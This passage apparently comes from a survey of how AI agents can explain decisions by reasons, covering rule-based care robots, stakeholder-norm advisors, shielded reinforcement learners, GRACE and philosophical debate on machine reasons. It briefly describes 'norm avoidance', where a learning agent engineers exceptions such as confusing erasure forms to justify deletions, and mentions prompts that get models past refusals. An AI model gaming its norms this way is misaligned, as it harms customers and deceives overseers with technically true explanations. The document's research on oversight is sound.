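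The answer to "why did you warn the patient?" is therefore only that no other action ranked higher, which is rather uninformative. The answer to "why didn't you charge your battery?" is more useful. Warning the patient reduces harm, and this matters more than keeping the battery ready, even if it somewhat reduces autonomy. Doing good doesn't affect the comparison because both actions score −1 on it. The paper's version of this answer omits that charging also scores −1 on harm, which accounts for half of the difference that satisfies clause 7.

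Liao, Anderson and Anderson prove that an action can come first in the ranking exactly when some extension accepts the argument for it, so the arguments never justify an action that the principle would not select. The proof doesn't determine which clause to cite, though. Clauses 3 and 5 both rank warning above notifying, but clause 3 requires a gain in autonomy, whereas clause 5 requires only that autonomy be no worse. Either clause is a correct explanation, but the patient would learn more from clause 3.

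### Norms from several stakeholders

The care robot has a single principle, but the people and institutions an agent affects often have different norms. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) proposes an advisory component for such cases. Each stakeholder supplies norms in advance, and the advisor builds arguments from them.

In their example, a smart speaker picks up signs of a grave danger to society. The stakeholders' norms are:

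- The law: the speaker must comply with the law, and companies doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR.
- The household: the speaker must protect its users' privacy, and must report grave dangers to the authorities.
- The manufacturer: the speaker must collect data without permission if it detects such a danger. A company registered in Norway, as the manufacturer is, also counts as doing business there.

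The advisor has four ways of looking for an agreement, and tries each only if the previous one leaves a dilemma:

1. It considers each stakeholder's norms separately. The law requires compliance, the household privacy and the manufacturer data collection, and the example treats any two of these as incompatible.
2. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one framework. Two preferred extensions remain, one with collecting data and reporting the danger, the other with protecting privacy.
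3. It lets arguments combine norms from different stakeholders. The manufacturer's definition of doing business in Norway now triggers the legal duty to comply with the GDPR. This makes matters worse, since there are now three preferred extensions.
4. It applies its own rules about whose norms take priority. The law outranks the manufacturer because the speaker collects data, and it outranks the household because there may be a grave danger. One extension is left, in which the speaker complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the danger.

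The explanation for reporting follows the attacks between the arguments. The only objection to reporting is the duty to protect privacy. The duty to comply with the law defeats this objection, because the law outranks the household when there may be a grave danger.

Oddly, the speaker complies with a data-protection law while giving up its users' privacy. This happens because the designers entered a list of conflicts that treats privacy as incompatible with complying with the law but compatible with complying with the GDPR. An overseer should check that list as carefully as the norms and the ranking.

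Liao and colleagues also consider a variant that replaces the rule about the GDPR with a legal permission for the speaker not to protect privacy. The third step then resolves the dilemma, and the speaker again complies with the law and reports the danger. The household would get a different explanation, based on a legal exception rather than on ranking one stakeholder above another. For sensitive applications, Liao and colleagues suggest stopping at the first step that resolves every dilemma, so that the advisor favours a stakeholder only when it has to.

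In an earlier version, *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) used a ranking of values to choose between extensions. In its example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana. One extension supports alerting the police, and the other supports not alerting them. If the extensions are compared by their most important values, alerting the police wins because legality ranks highest. If they are compared by their least important values, they tie because both include health, which ranks lowest. The explanation includes the method of comparison, which an overseer needs for the same reason as in Corporal O'Reilly's case.

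### Explaining a broken rule

An agent that can't follow all its rules may have to explain why it broke one. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) describes a robot shopping for an owner who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one. One rule requires it to leave the shop with as many items as possible, and a higher-priority rule forbids leaving with anything it hasn't bought. Breaking a higher-priority rule is worse than any number of lower-priority violations. Rules with equal priority have weights, so the planner can trade them off.

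The robot buys the glasses and leaves. If the owner asks why it didn't leave with everything, the program works out the answer in three steps:

1. It checks that the question is based on something true. If the owner had asked why the robot bought nothing, it would have replied that it bought the glasses.
2. It checks whether the robot could have done otherwise. If the owner had asked why it didn't buy everything, it would have replied that this was impossible.
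3. It plans the trip again, this time requiring the robot to leave with everything. The best such plan is to pick up both items, pay for the watch and walk out with the unpaid glasses.

The robot replies that it could have left with everything, but that this would have broken more important rules. The owner can then ask for the alternative plan and the rules it would have broken. A record-keeping agent built this way could likewise explain why it broke the six-year clause. It would make a new plan that keeps the record, and find that this plan violates the higher-priority duty to erase.

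The robot can also say when its rules did not determine a choice. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, the owner asks the robot why it bought the glasses. It replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and describes how it could have bought the watch instead. This answer is better than a made-up reason for preferring the glasses.

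### What the match guarantees

All three designs use the same norms, scores and priorities to make a decision and to explain it. If the program works as specified, the explanation is therefore faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the choice. Explanations of learned policies are not guaranteed to be faithful.

Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the robot has followed an optimal plan, so the program has no reply for cases in which the alternative would have been better. If a fault in the planner had made the robot steal the glasses, it could not have reported that it should have acted differently. The program records the rules broken in both the actual plan and the alternative, so an overseer can compare them to look for such faults.

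The guarantee also covers less when norms only block actions. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes SocialBot, a dialogue agent that checks people's wishes before acting. In one example, Karli says the agent must share her health conditions with her children, but later tells it not to share her medical records. The later prohibition covers everything the earlier duty did, so the agent may no longer tell the children.

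This norm is a good explanation of a refusal to tell them. But if Karli had never added the prohibition, her first instruction would not fully explain why the agent told them, because in this design "you must share" only makes sharing permissible. The agent needs some other reason to propose it. The same would be true of a record-keeping agent whose clean-up routine proposed deletions and whose norms could only block them. The duty to erase would explain why the deletion was allowed, but the overseer would also have to look at the routine to find out why it was proposed.

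### When the agent has the facts wrong

If the patient took the medication but the robot recorded a refusal, the robot would give the same warning and the same explanation as after a real refusal. All ten arguments in the example start from the scores, so none has a perception among its premises. An overseer therefore also needs a log of the perceptions to compare with what happened. The step from perceptions to scores needs a separate check, for instance by asking an ethicist whether a warning after a refusal deserves a 1 on minimising harm.

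Liao, Anderson and Anderson add a way of handling perceptions that contradict each other. In their example, the robot perceives that its battery is both low and fully charged, and also that the battery is abnormal. The perception of a low battery counts against that of a full charge, but the reverse holds only if the battery is normal, so the robot concludes that the battery is low. It can explain this conclusion in the same way as an action. The method relies on rules that someone has written about which perceptions conflict, and it doesn't help with a mistaken refusal, which contradicts no other perception.

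The shopping robot's program gives an overseer more to check. For each broken rule, it finds the smallest set of timed facts that proves the violation. In the alternative plan, those facts are that the robot, at the last step, had left the shop, was holding the glasses and hadn't bought them. An overseer could compare similar evidence about what the robot actually did with a camera recording and a receipt. But Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the robot fully understands its environment. If it had the wrong price for the watch, it might say that buying both items was impossible when it wasn't. The program doesn't look for why something is impossible, so the overseer would have to ask about the price separately.

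An agent can be as uncertain about what a person wants as about what its sensors detect. Olson and colleagues distinguish the norms that Karli states from the beliefs that the agent infers. Karli may have forbidden the agent to share her medical records but still be happy for her mother to know her prescriptions, and not have mentioned it. Where nobody has stated a norm and the agent can't tell whether an action is allowed, it uses a default chosen by its designers, which either forbids or permits the action. If the default forbids it, the agent can accurately say that Karli hasn't allowed the action, but not that she has forbidden it. An overseer can tell which explanation applies by checking whether Karli stated the norm.

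### When the principle is wrong

An explanation can also be faithful to a bad principle. In clause 7 of the care robot's principle, the minimum for autonomy is still −4, the value GenEth started with, because none of the ethicists' cases required a higher one. The smallest improvement on harm can therefore justify the greatest possible loss of autonomy, and an ethicist who had considered such a case might well object. Because the clause is explicit, an overseer can find this problem before the robot works with patients.

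It is harder to find out why a clause has its particular minimums. Liao, Anderson and Anderson leave the link between the principle and its training cases for future work, so their explanations cite the clause but not the cases behind it. An overseer who has the cases could look for the judgments that raised each minimum, and could ask other ethicists whether they agree with the ranking in new cases.

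The Jiminy advisor takes the rules about who outranks whom as given, so the stakeholders have to review them separately. It responds only to situations that match the condition of some norm. In all others, the agent follows its ordinary program and there is no ethical explanation. An overseer who reviews only the advisor's explanations will therefore miss the situations that nobody foresaw, and should also review a sample of the decisions that the agent made without consulting the advisor.

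*Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019) describes a system in which a user can test a robot's rules, written in temporal logic, through conversation. The user can add a rule or suppose that one is absent, and ask what the robot would then do. For example, without the ban on taking unpaid goods, the shopping robot should leave with both items. An overseer could ask the record-keeping agent what it would do if it had no duty to erase unlawfully processed data. If it would still delete the record, another of its rules is enough to require the deletion, and the overseer can find that rule by removing the rules one at a time.

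## How can a reinforcement learning agent be given reasons it can state?

The agents in the last section can explain their choices because they decide by explicit rules and principles. A reinforcement learning agent instead learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, a number it receives after each step. Training produces a policy, which assigns an action to every state the agent may encounter. Many agents learn a policy by estimating how much long-run reward each action will bring in each state and taking the action with the highest estimate. If the record-keeping agent had learned this way, it could answer "why did you delete the record?" only by saying that deletion had the highest estimate.

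Designers can add rewards for good conduct and penalties for bad, but Knoks and Slavkovik see two problems with treating these numbers as reasons. First, an action often has several reasons for and against it but gets only one number. If deleting the record earns a reward of 3, the number doesn't show whether the contract counted for nothing or for −2 against a 5 for obeying the statute. Second, reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and one can't always add them up.

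Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, keep the reasons separate from the reward. They give the agent a reason theory, a set of default rules linking facts to the actions those facts favour, with priorities among the rules. The agent uses this theory to work out its duties, and the learned policy may choose only among actions that comply with them.

### Horty's logic of reasons

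The reason theory is based on a logic developed by John Horty. To see how it works, take the six-year clause again and add a rule about court orders:

- **Background facts:** The record is two years old, the processing was unlawful, and the company can't both keep and erase the record.
- **Default rules:** (A) If a record is less than six years old, keep it. (B) If the processing was unlawful, erase the record. (C) If a court has ordered the company to preserve the record, keep it.
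- **Priorities:** C outranks B, and B outranks A.

The "if" part of each rule is a reason for the action in the second part. To find out which rules the agent should follow, one picks a set of rules to accept, which Horty calls a scenario, and tests every rule against it:

- A rule is triggered if its "if" part follows from the facts and the conclusions of the accepted rules.
- It is conflicted if those facts and conclusions imply the opposite of its own conclusion.
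- It is defeated if some triggered rule with a higher priority has a conclusion that, given the facts, rules out its own.

A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. Accepting only B gives the following results:

| Rule | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: under six years old, so keep | Yes | Yes | Yes, by B | No |
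| B: unlawful processing, so erase | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| C: court order, so keep | No | Yes | No | No |

Only B is binding, so this scenario is proper. It is the only proper one, because accepting A alone fails when B defeats A, and accepting both fails when their conclusions contradict each other. The agent must therefore erase the record. It can state its reason (the unlawful processing), the opposing reason (the age of the record) and the priority of the first over the second.

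If a court had ordered the company to preserve the record, C would be the only binding rule. The six-year clause would not become binding again, because B is still triggered and outranks it, even though C defeats B. The agent would cite only the court order, although the contract is also a reason to keep the record.

If nobody had ranked A and B, and there were no court order, accepting A alone and accepting B alone would both be proper scenarios. Baum and colleagues have the agent choose between such scenarios at random. An honest explanation would have to mention the random choice, since the chosen rule was no stronger than the other.

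### From reasons to permitted actions

The agent of Baum and colleagues delivers a package in a simple simulated world, where a narrow bridge connects two shores. If it walks into somebody on the bridge, that person falls into the water. Anyone in the water drowns after a while unless the agent pulls them out. The agent should learn two rules: wait if there is a person on the bridge, and rescue anyone who is drowning. At each step it does the following:

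1. It registers which morally relevant facts hold.
2. It checks which next moves are compatible with each duty. If two duties have no move in common, it adds to the background facts that it can't fulfil both.
3. It computes the proper scenarios and picks one.
4. It removes every move that would violate a duty in that scenario, and the policy chooses among the rest.

Engineers call the filter in the last step a shield. Suppose one person is drowning while another stands on the bridge and blocks the way, and the agent has no priority between its rule about rescuing and its rule about waiting. The rescue requires moving down onto the bridge, which the waiting rule forbids. If the agent happens to pick the waiting rule, the shield removes "down" from the available actions. The policy can still choose to move left, right or up, stay put, or pull somebody out of the water.

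The "normative supervisor" of Neufeld and colleagues also filters out forbidden actions, but its designers supply the rules in advance. The agent of Baum and colleagues starts with no rules and learns them from a "moral judge", which can be a person or a program. When the agent does something wrong, the judge names the duty it should have fulfilled and the reason for it, for example that it should have rescued the person in the water because they were drowning. The agent adds this rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above every rule it acted on. The next time the two duties conflict, it will attempt the rescue.

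This is a natural way for people to give feedback, but the agent can learn more from it than the judge meant. Suppose a record-keeping agent erases a record as required, and the judge objects only that it should also have logged the deletion. The update then ranks the logging rule above the erasure rule, though nobody compared their importance. If a proper log entry required keeping a copy of the record, the agent would keep the copy.

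Contradictory feedback is a worse problem. If one judge ranks rescuing above waiting and another later does the reverse, each rule defeats the other, and neither duty is binding when the two duties conflict. Baum and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

The agent also can't fully explain a learned rule. It can say that it attempted the rescue because somebody was drowning. But Knoks and Slavkovik point out that explaining why such a fact is a reason requires a substantive moral theory, which might appeal to bad consequences or to respect for people's dignity. This agent has no such theory and could only report that a judge had taught it the rule. Storing each correction with the case that prompted it would help an overseer check whether the judge was right.

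### Tests on the bridge

The 2024 paper contains no experiments. Dargasz (2025) built and tested a version of the agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. In this version, the judge was a program that taught the agent to rank rescuing people above not pushing them off the bridge. The shield enforced only the duty not to push. When the duty to rescue was binding, a separately trained neural network picked every move until the rescue was complete.

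After 100 episodes of feedback, the agent had learned both rules and the intended priority. A display showed which relevant facts held, which duties the agent accepted and how it ranked its rules. In 1,000 test episodes, the agent delivered every package and rescued someone in all 631 episodes in which somebody ended up in the water. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times and detected a conflict between its duties the same number of times, so it seems to have pushed people only when its priorities allowed it.

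For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent on a single reward that combined deliveries, rescues and a penalty for pushing, weighted so that the best policy would put the moral goals first. This agent did better: it carried out a rescue in all 874 episodes in which somebody fell in, and it pushed nobody. When a person blocked the bridge, it waited for them to move and still reached the drowning person in time.

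In reply, Dargasz argues that this agent had learned how long people take to drown in this simulation, and that one wouldn't want a real robot to rely on that. This is a reasonable objection to the comparison, but the result also reveals a problem with the reason-based agent's explanations. That agent would explain a push by saying that it couldn't both rescue one person and avoid pushing the other. In fact it could have done both by waiting. It detected a conflict because the design counts only the move picked by the rescue network as compatible with the duty to rescue. A more accurate explanation would be that the agent had a duty to rescue people as fast as possible. An overseer who heard this could ask whether a short delay would have mattered.

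The agent's reasons also don't account for how likely a rescue is to succeed. In another test, every episode began with one person drowning and another blocking the way. A collision had a 50% chance of pushing the second person into the water, and the person already in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent pushed people in 456 times and made 761 successful rescues. When the chance of drowning was 30%, the agent still pushed people in 450 times but made only 413 successful rescues. Its explanation would have been the same in both cases, because the reason theory contains no probabilities.

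Dargasz sees an advantage in this, since a morally trivial change, such as from 10% to 11%, can't reverse the agent's priorities. But Dargasz also acknowledges that a large change arguably should affect them. The agent doesn't use the version of Horty's logic in which the priorities themselves depend on reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik make a related criticism of a different system with a fixed ranking of values. They note that a child's life matters more than a dinner promise, but that promises may matter more than welfare in other situations.

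### Right reasons, wrong moves

An agent that identifies its duty correctly still has to learn how to fulfil it. In one test, Dargasz had people fall into the water at the bridge instead of at the shore. The agent still recognised its duty to rescue them, but it usually headed for the old spot. Somebody fell in during 396 of the 1,000 episodes, and the agent earned the reward for a rescue only 99 times. An overseer who looked only at the agent's reasons would have thought a rescue was under way.

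The shield can fail too. Dargasz trained its network in a world with two bridges, where somebody always stood on the left one, and then moved that person to the right one. The agent pushed people into the water 438 times in 1,000 episodes without detecting any conflict. This happened because the network didn't recognise the danger on the right bridge, not because the agent's rules or priorities were wrong. Retraining the relevant networks solved both problems.

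The judge and the agent can also interpret the same duty differently. In these tests the judge expected the agent to rescue whoever had fallen in first. The rescue network was rewarded only when nobody was left in the water, so it learned to start with the nearest person. In one case the agent pushed somebody in on its way to a rescue and then saved that person first. The judge's feedback couldn't correct this, because the agent already had the rule that it should rescue drowning people. Correcting it would require either a more specific rule about whom to rescue first or a different reward for the rescue network.

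These failures show that the guarantee is much weaker here than for the symbolic agents. If the program works as specified, it derived its duties from the reasons it displays. Whether its movements fulfil those duties depends on what the networks learned, so an overseer needs a record of the movements and their results as well as the reasons.

### Correcting a therapy assistant

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend this kind of reason theory to other AI agents, including those based on language models. Their rules are templates, so a single rule about private data covers a patient's name, address and location. They illustrate the approach with an imaginary therapy assistant that begins with two rules:

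1. If information is private, protect it.
2. If the patient expresses a wish, follow it.

The second rule outranks the first. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Only the first rule applies, because the patient's location is private and the message contains no request that would trigger the second. The assistant's only duty is therefore to protect the location, which prevents it from alerting emergency services effectively, and it does nothing.

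A human adviser then tells the assistant that it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The assistant adds a third rule, "if harm is foreseeable, report it", and ranks it above the rule about privacy. If it received the same message again, it would report the risk and could explain that the patient was in foreseeable danger, which outweighed the duty to keep their location private.

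Baum and colleagues distinguish internal from external justification, which helps explain the assistant's original mistake. An action is internally justified if the reasons the agent has favour it overall, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist favour it overall. Doing nothing was internally justified because the assistant's only applicable rule was the one about privacy. It was not externally justified, because the danger to the patient was a reason to report whether or not the assistant had a rule about it. An explanation drawn from the assistant's reason theory can establish only internal justification, so the adviser had to look beyond that theory to notice that the reason to report was missing.

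A second message shows that the correction was narrow. The patient again announces the plan but now also asks the assistant not to intervene, which triggers all three rules. Reporting the danger outranks protecting the location, but nobody has ranked it against following the patient's wishes. The reason theory therefore permits the assistant either to report the danger or to respect the request. Jahn and colleagues leave this choice to the underlying AI agent, which might consider how serious the risk is, whether an intervention would succeed, or which option best serves its therapeutic goal.

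In their example the assistant reports the danger. Its reason theory would have supported staying silent equally well, so "the harm was foreseeable" explains why reporting was permissible but not why the assistant chose it. Ideally, the adviser would add the missing priority before a patient's life depended on it. A program could help by searching the reason theory for pairs of rules that can conflict but have no ranking, and prompting the adviser to rank them.

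The example shows how the method is supposed to work but doesn't test it. Jahn and colleagues leave for future work whether the system can take advice from real human overseers and how good its justifications are.

### Judging the learner's conduct

Another approach is to have a separate program judge what the learner does. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes AJAR ("A Judging Agents-based RL-framework"), an earlier framework by Alcaraz and co-authors. Judging agents decide whether the learner acted well according to a particular moral value. The framework turns their verdict into a number and combines it with the reward for the main task.

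This is of limited use for explaining a decision. The judges may have good reasons for their verdict, but the learner receives only a number. Someone could later run the judges again on a particular deletion to assess whether it was right. That would justify the deletion without showing how the learner arrived at it. In Baum and colleagues' agent, by contrast, the reasons restrict the choice as the agent makes it.

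The thesis proposes π-NoCCHIO, which builds partly on AJAR and on the Jiminy advisor described earlier. Advisors that represent different stakeholders supervise the learner, and a symbolic program works out from their arguments whether a norm applies in the current context. Some reasons make a norm inapplicable, and further reasons can reinstate it. For example, a medical emergency might make a ban on speeding inapplicable, and the news that an ambulance has already arrived might reinstate the ban. Writing down all such reasons by hand is laborious, so Alcaraz also presents an algorithm that extracts them automatically. In GRACE and the bridge agent, the reasons come from corrections, one case at a time.

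A learning agent can game its norms, much as other agents exploit flaws in their rewards. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Exceptions give the agent one way to do it, because it can bring about the circumstances that defeat a norm. Suppose a record-keeping agent earns a reward for freeing storage space, but must keep each record unless the customer asks for its erasure. The agent might learn to send customers a confusing form that requests erasure, and could then truthfully explain every deletion by saying that the customer had asked for it. To detect this, an overseer has to check how the facts in an explanation came about, and in particular whether the agent caused them.

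Reasons can also have weights instead of a ranking. Jahn and colleagues mention one such approach by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, who estimate the weights with a search algorithm. In Horty's logic, a rule is defeated by a single higher-ranking rule, so three lesser reasons to keep a record can never jointly outweigh one higher-ranking reason to erase it. Weights can allow the three to prevail, and the agent could then explain that they were decisive together. However, a customer may find it harder to dispute a weight that a program estimated than a priority that a person set.

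### Choices that the reasons leave open

The main objection to all designs that filter actions is that the reasons explain only why the agent ruled actions out. In the bridge example, the shield removed "down" and allowed five other moves. If the agent moves left, the person on the bridge explains why it didn't move down. But the only explanation for why it moved left instead of staying put is that the policy estimated a higher reward for moving left. The reason theory was supposed to improve on that kind of explanation.

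Often, several permitted actions are morally equivalent, and the agent needs no moral reason for choosing among them. "It was the quickest permitted route" is then a good answer, and a human courier would probably give the same one. Likewise, the record-keeping agent needs no moral reason for erasing one record before another if it must erase both today.

The objection is serious when the remaining options differ in ways that matter and the reason theory doesn't cover the difference, as with the patient who asks the assistant not to intervene. It is most serious at the start of training, when the agent has no rules, so every action is permitted and none has a reason behind it. An agent should therefore distinguish "my reasons required this" from "my reasons allowed this, and I expected it to bring the most reward".

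Dargasz's agent would make it fairly easy to check which of these applies, at least for duties that the shield enforces. The policy gives the shield a ranked list of moves, and the shield selects the first one it classifies as safe. If an overseer could see the list, a blocked first choice would show that the norm changed what the agent did. If the shield selected the first choice, the norm explains only why the move was permissible, because the agent would have made it without the shield.

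But this check can miss a norm's influence during training. In the world where somebody permanently blocks the left bridge, Dargasz first trained the delivery policy without the shield, and it learned to cross the left bridge, the shorter route. With the shield switched on, the agent kept trying to step onto that bridge and delivered none of its packages in 1,000 episodes. A policy trained with the shield took the right bridge and delivered all of them. The shield may never have to block anything on that route, so the norm would seem from the list to have made no difference, even though the agent learned the longer route because of it.

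## Can an AI system act for a reason?

The bridge agent's display shows that someone is drowning and that the agent has accepted a duty to rescue them. We would naturally call the drowning the agent's reason, but a sceptic could reply that a program has only causes. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, grants that a robot's programming and surroundings explain its behaviour, but asks whether the robot can also have motivating reasons, that is, whether it can act on considerations that it takes to favour the action.

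Philosophers disagree about how much acting for a reason requires, even of people. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* lists three accounts of what ties an action to an accountable agent. Donald Davidson requires the action to arise from suitable intentional states, such as beliefs and desires. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require the process that produces the action to respond to reasons. Christine Korsgaard requires the action to rest on the agent's own normative commitments. So people who agree on everything a record-keeping agent does could still disagree about whether it acts for reasons.

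*Against Coercion* (2026) uses an undemanding version of Fischer and Ravizza's account, which requires only that, in at least one other situation, the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. According to the paper, current language models arguably show some of this ability because they have to keep track of what their users want. The record-keeping agent would qualify if a valid consent on file would have led it to keep the record, provided that reading the file counts as recognising a reason. This proviso matters because a thermostat also behaves differently in a warmer room, and nobody thinks it recognises a reason to switch off the heating.

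### The case from how well AI systems work

Schmidt, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's outputs by its own practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the premise that we use AI systems because they work so well for us. One way to fill in the argument is to suppose that the record-keeping agent decides correctly about thousands of records, including combinations of consents, contracts and court orders that nobody listed in advance. It could hardly do so unless those facts affected its decisions roughly as they should. An explanation that cites the missing consent as the agent's reason then identifies what makes the agent useful, which a list of its computations would not.

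Schmidt's view of trust fits this reading. In an interview (Schmidt and Steffen 2025), Schmidt holds that a system is trustworthy for a user only if it shares the user's goal and pursues it competently on the basis of the relevant information. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues also give a practical motive in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They argue that explanations in terms of reasons are especially suitable when the person who has to make the final decision disagrees with an AI system's recommendation, because somebody has to be properly responsible for the result.

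However, good performance isn't strong enough evidence to support the argument, because an agent that simply deletes inactive accounts will also work well if most customers without consent stopped logging in years ago.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies to this line of work, arguing that it fails on both main philosophical views of reason explanations. On the first view, a reason explanation describes the agent's causal states or dispositions, and it is unclear how the states of a black-box model could amount to treating something as counting in favour of a decision. On the second, a reason explanation interprets the decision and must show it in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. The explainer must then be able to explain why the decision-maker considers the reasons given important, but black-box models have no recognisable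 concerns on which to base an answer.

Part of this challenge can be tested experimentally. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) assigns reasons to individual neurons and reports that intervening on a neuron changes the output in the way its assigned reasons predict. This shows that the neuron plays a causal role, but Graff could accept that and still ask what makes its activity a reason for the network. The interpretative view is hard even for the bridge agent to satisfy, because the agent cannot itself explain why drowning matters. A language model would give a long explanation, but Graff also requires the explanation to be accurate.

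### The argument that optimisers cannot be governed by norms

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that systems built on optimisation cannot be governed by norms. The main target is language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's outputs, a second model learns from the rankings to give each output a single score, and training adjusts the first model to produce outputs that score highly.

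Sarma requires two capacities. Incommensurability is the capacity to treat some boundaries as categorical, so that no gain elsewhere can compensate for crossing them. Apophatic responsiveness is the capacity to stop when something threatens such a boundary, even if continuing has the highest expected value. Sarma gives the example of an aircraft in a storm with contradictory instrument readings. The autopilot keeps computing a solution from them, while a human pilot suspends the process because continuing on such readings is impermissible.

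The argument can be set out like this:

1. A system can be governed by norms only if it has both capacities.
2. The alarm that makes it stop must work without inference and stand outside the process it interrupts. Otherwise a faulty system would have to diagnose itself, its monitor would need another monitor, and so on without end.
3. In a system built on optimisation, maximising an objective determines every internal step and every output, and nothing stands outside the maximisation.
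4. Optimisation puts all values on one scale, so every boundary gives way if the gain is large enough. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction.
5. A maximiser faced with a violation moves to the next-best option. It never stops because continuing is forbidden.
6. Therefore, no system built on optimisation can be governed by norms, however capable it becomes.

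Premise 3 is the most open to dispute, because it treats how a system was trained as how it runs. A language model answers a question by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next piece of text and selecting a piece, normally without using the model that scored its outputs in training. Training kept the internal mechanisms that scored well, but those mechanisms need not calculate or maximise a score. A network could score well in training by learning the rule "if there is a preservation order, stop", without weighing the order against anything else.

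Sarma accepts this point about people. In reply to the objection that humans are also products of optimisation, Sarma says that evolution selected for fitness but produced creatures that carry out their adaptations rather than calculate fitness from moment to moment. The same could be true of a trained network. Sarma's evidence against this is that cleverly worded prompts can get language models to comply with requests they were trained to refuse. This shows that many trained refusals fail under pressure, which is a good reason not to rely on them, but it doesn't show that training can never produce a reliable one.

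Premise 4 is also doubtful. The shopping robot from earlier has an optimising planner, but it treats theft as worse than any number of lower-priority violations, so no quantity of watches would make it steal. Sarma dismisses such orderings, arguing that the system must at some point stop pursuing the higher value and turn to the lower one, which reveals when the higher value becomes tradeable. But the robot doesn't trade the higher value for the lower one, because it uses the lower-priority rule only to choose between plans that do equally well on the higher-priority one.

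Sarma says that GRACE, the design behind the therapy assistant, confirms the argument because it has to add normative reasoning from outside. Yet an appendix leaves open whether a component that doesn't optimise could meet the requirements in a particular system. GRACE's rules restrict what the assistant may do regardless of the reward it expects, and whether they count as outside the assistant depends on where one draws its boundary. The rules do work by inference, which premise 2 rules out, but an alarm that works without inference can also break. The regress therefore seems to show that every monitor is fallible, as the pilot is too.

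Even if the argument were sound, it might not settle whether a system can act for a reason. Most of the norms in the deletion case are defeasible, and following one doesn't require treating it as unbreakable. Someone who would break a promise to come to dinner in order to save a drowning child can still, on an ordinary evening, come because they promised. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* offers an alternative to Sarma's sharp line between agents and instruments. It treats acting for reasons as one of several dimensions of agency, alongside goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and the ability to affect the world directly. A system could then score high on planning and low on acting for reasons.

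### What the agent's states are about

If the agent deletes a record because the company had no consent, something in the agent has to represent the lack of consent. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models have states with a meaning of their own. On Keshet's view, they are like a thermometer, whose reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading is malfunctioning, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken. Language models select each piece of text from a probability distribution, and Keshet argues that randomness in the selection doesn't make it a choice. A reasoning model may produce several explanations and select the most frequent one, but this doesn't amount to weighing them as competing reasons.

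This describes the model at a level where reasons would be hard to find in anyone, since a description of a judge's neurons wouldn't mention reasons either. Keshet also relies on the claim that training teaches a model only the statistical patterns of text, without using the model's own sampled outputs. That fits the first stage of training, but reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the model's own outputs and rewards them for qualities such as accuracy. This removes one of the grounds for denying that the model's states mean anything to it, but doesn't prove that they do.

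Cappelen and Dever ask what would give an AI system's states one content rather than another. They favour theories on which content depends partly on the system's history and surroundings, so inspecting its internals wouldn't be enough to determine that content. Suppose a signal inside the record-keeping agent switches on whenever the consent field is blank, and in training a blank field always meant the customer had not consented. Then a database error blanks the field of a customer who did consent, and the agent deletes the record. If the signal is about consent, the agent acted on a false belief. If it is about the field, the agent never acted on the lack of consent, even in the cases it got right. The answer may depend on whether one looks at what training selected the signal for or what the company now uses it for.

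The problem looks easier for agents that store their beliefs and plans as English sentences and consult them before acting. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that such agents have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories, including the theory that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner language, which for these agents is English. Some functionalists would disagree, because they require an internal organisation more like that of humans.

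### Speaking as if the agent had reasons

One can also leave these questions open, and still predict and explain a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that adopting this stance assumes nothing about what the system is really like. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli defends explanations in this form or something close to it, and argues that if they also track the system's behaviour, they are in many cases enough for assessing whether an automated decision is justified.

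Some philosophers hold that if treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals works well enough, then it really has them. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes deciding whether an AI system has free will by asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. Sarma objects that treating AI systems as intentional agents does not work well enough. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 court case, lawyers filed a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented, after it assured them that the cases were real. They had treated it as if it knew the law. But this seems to show only that they attributed the wrong beliefs and goals to it. Somebody who had treated it as trying to give a helpful-looking answer would have been less surprised by the invented citations.

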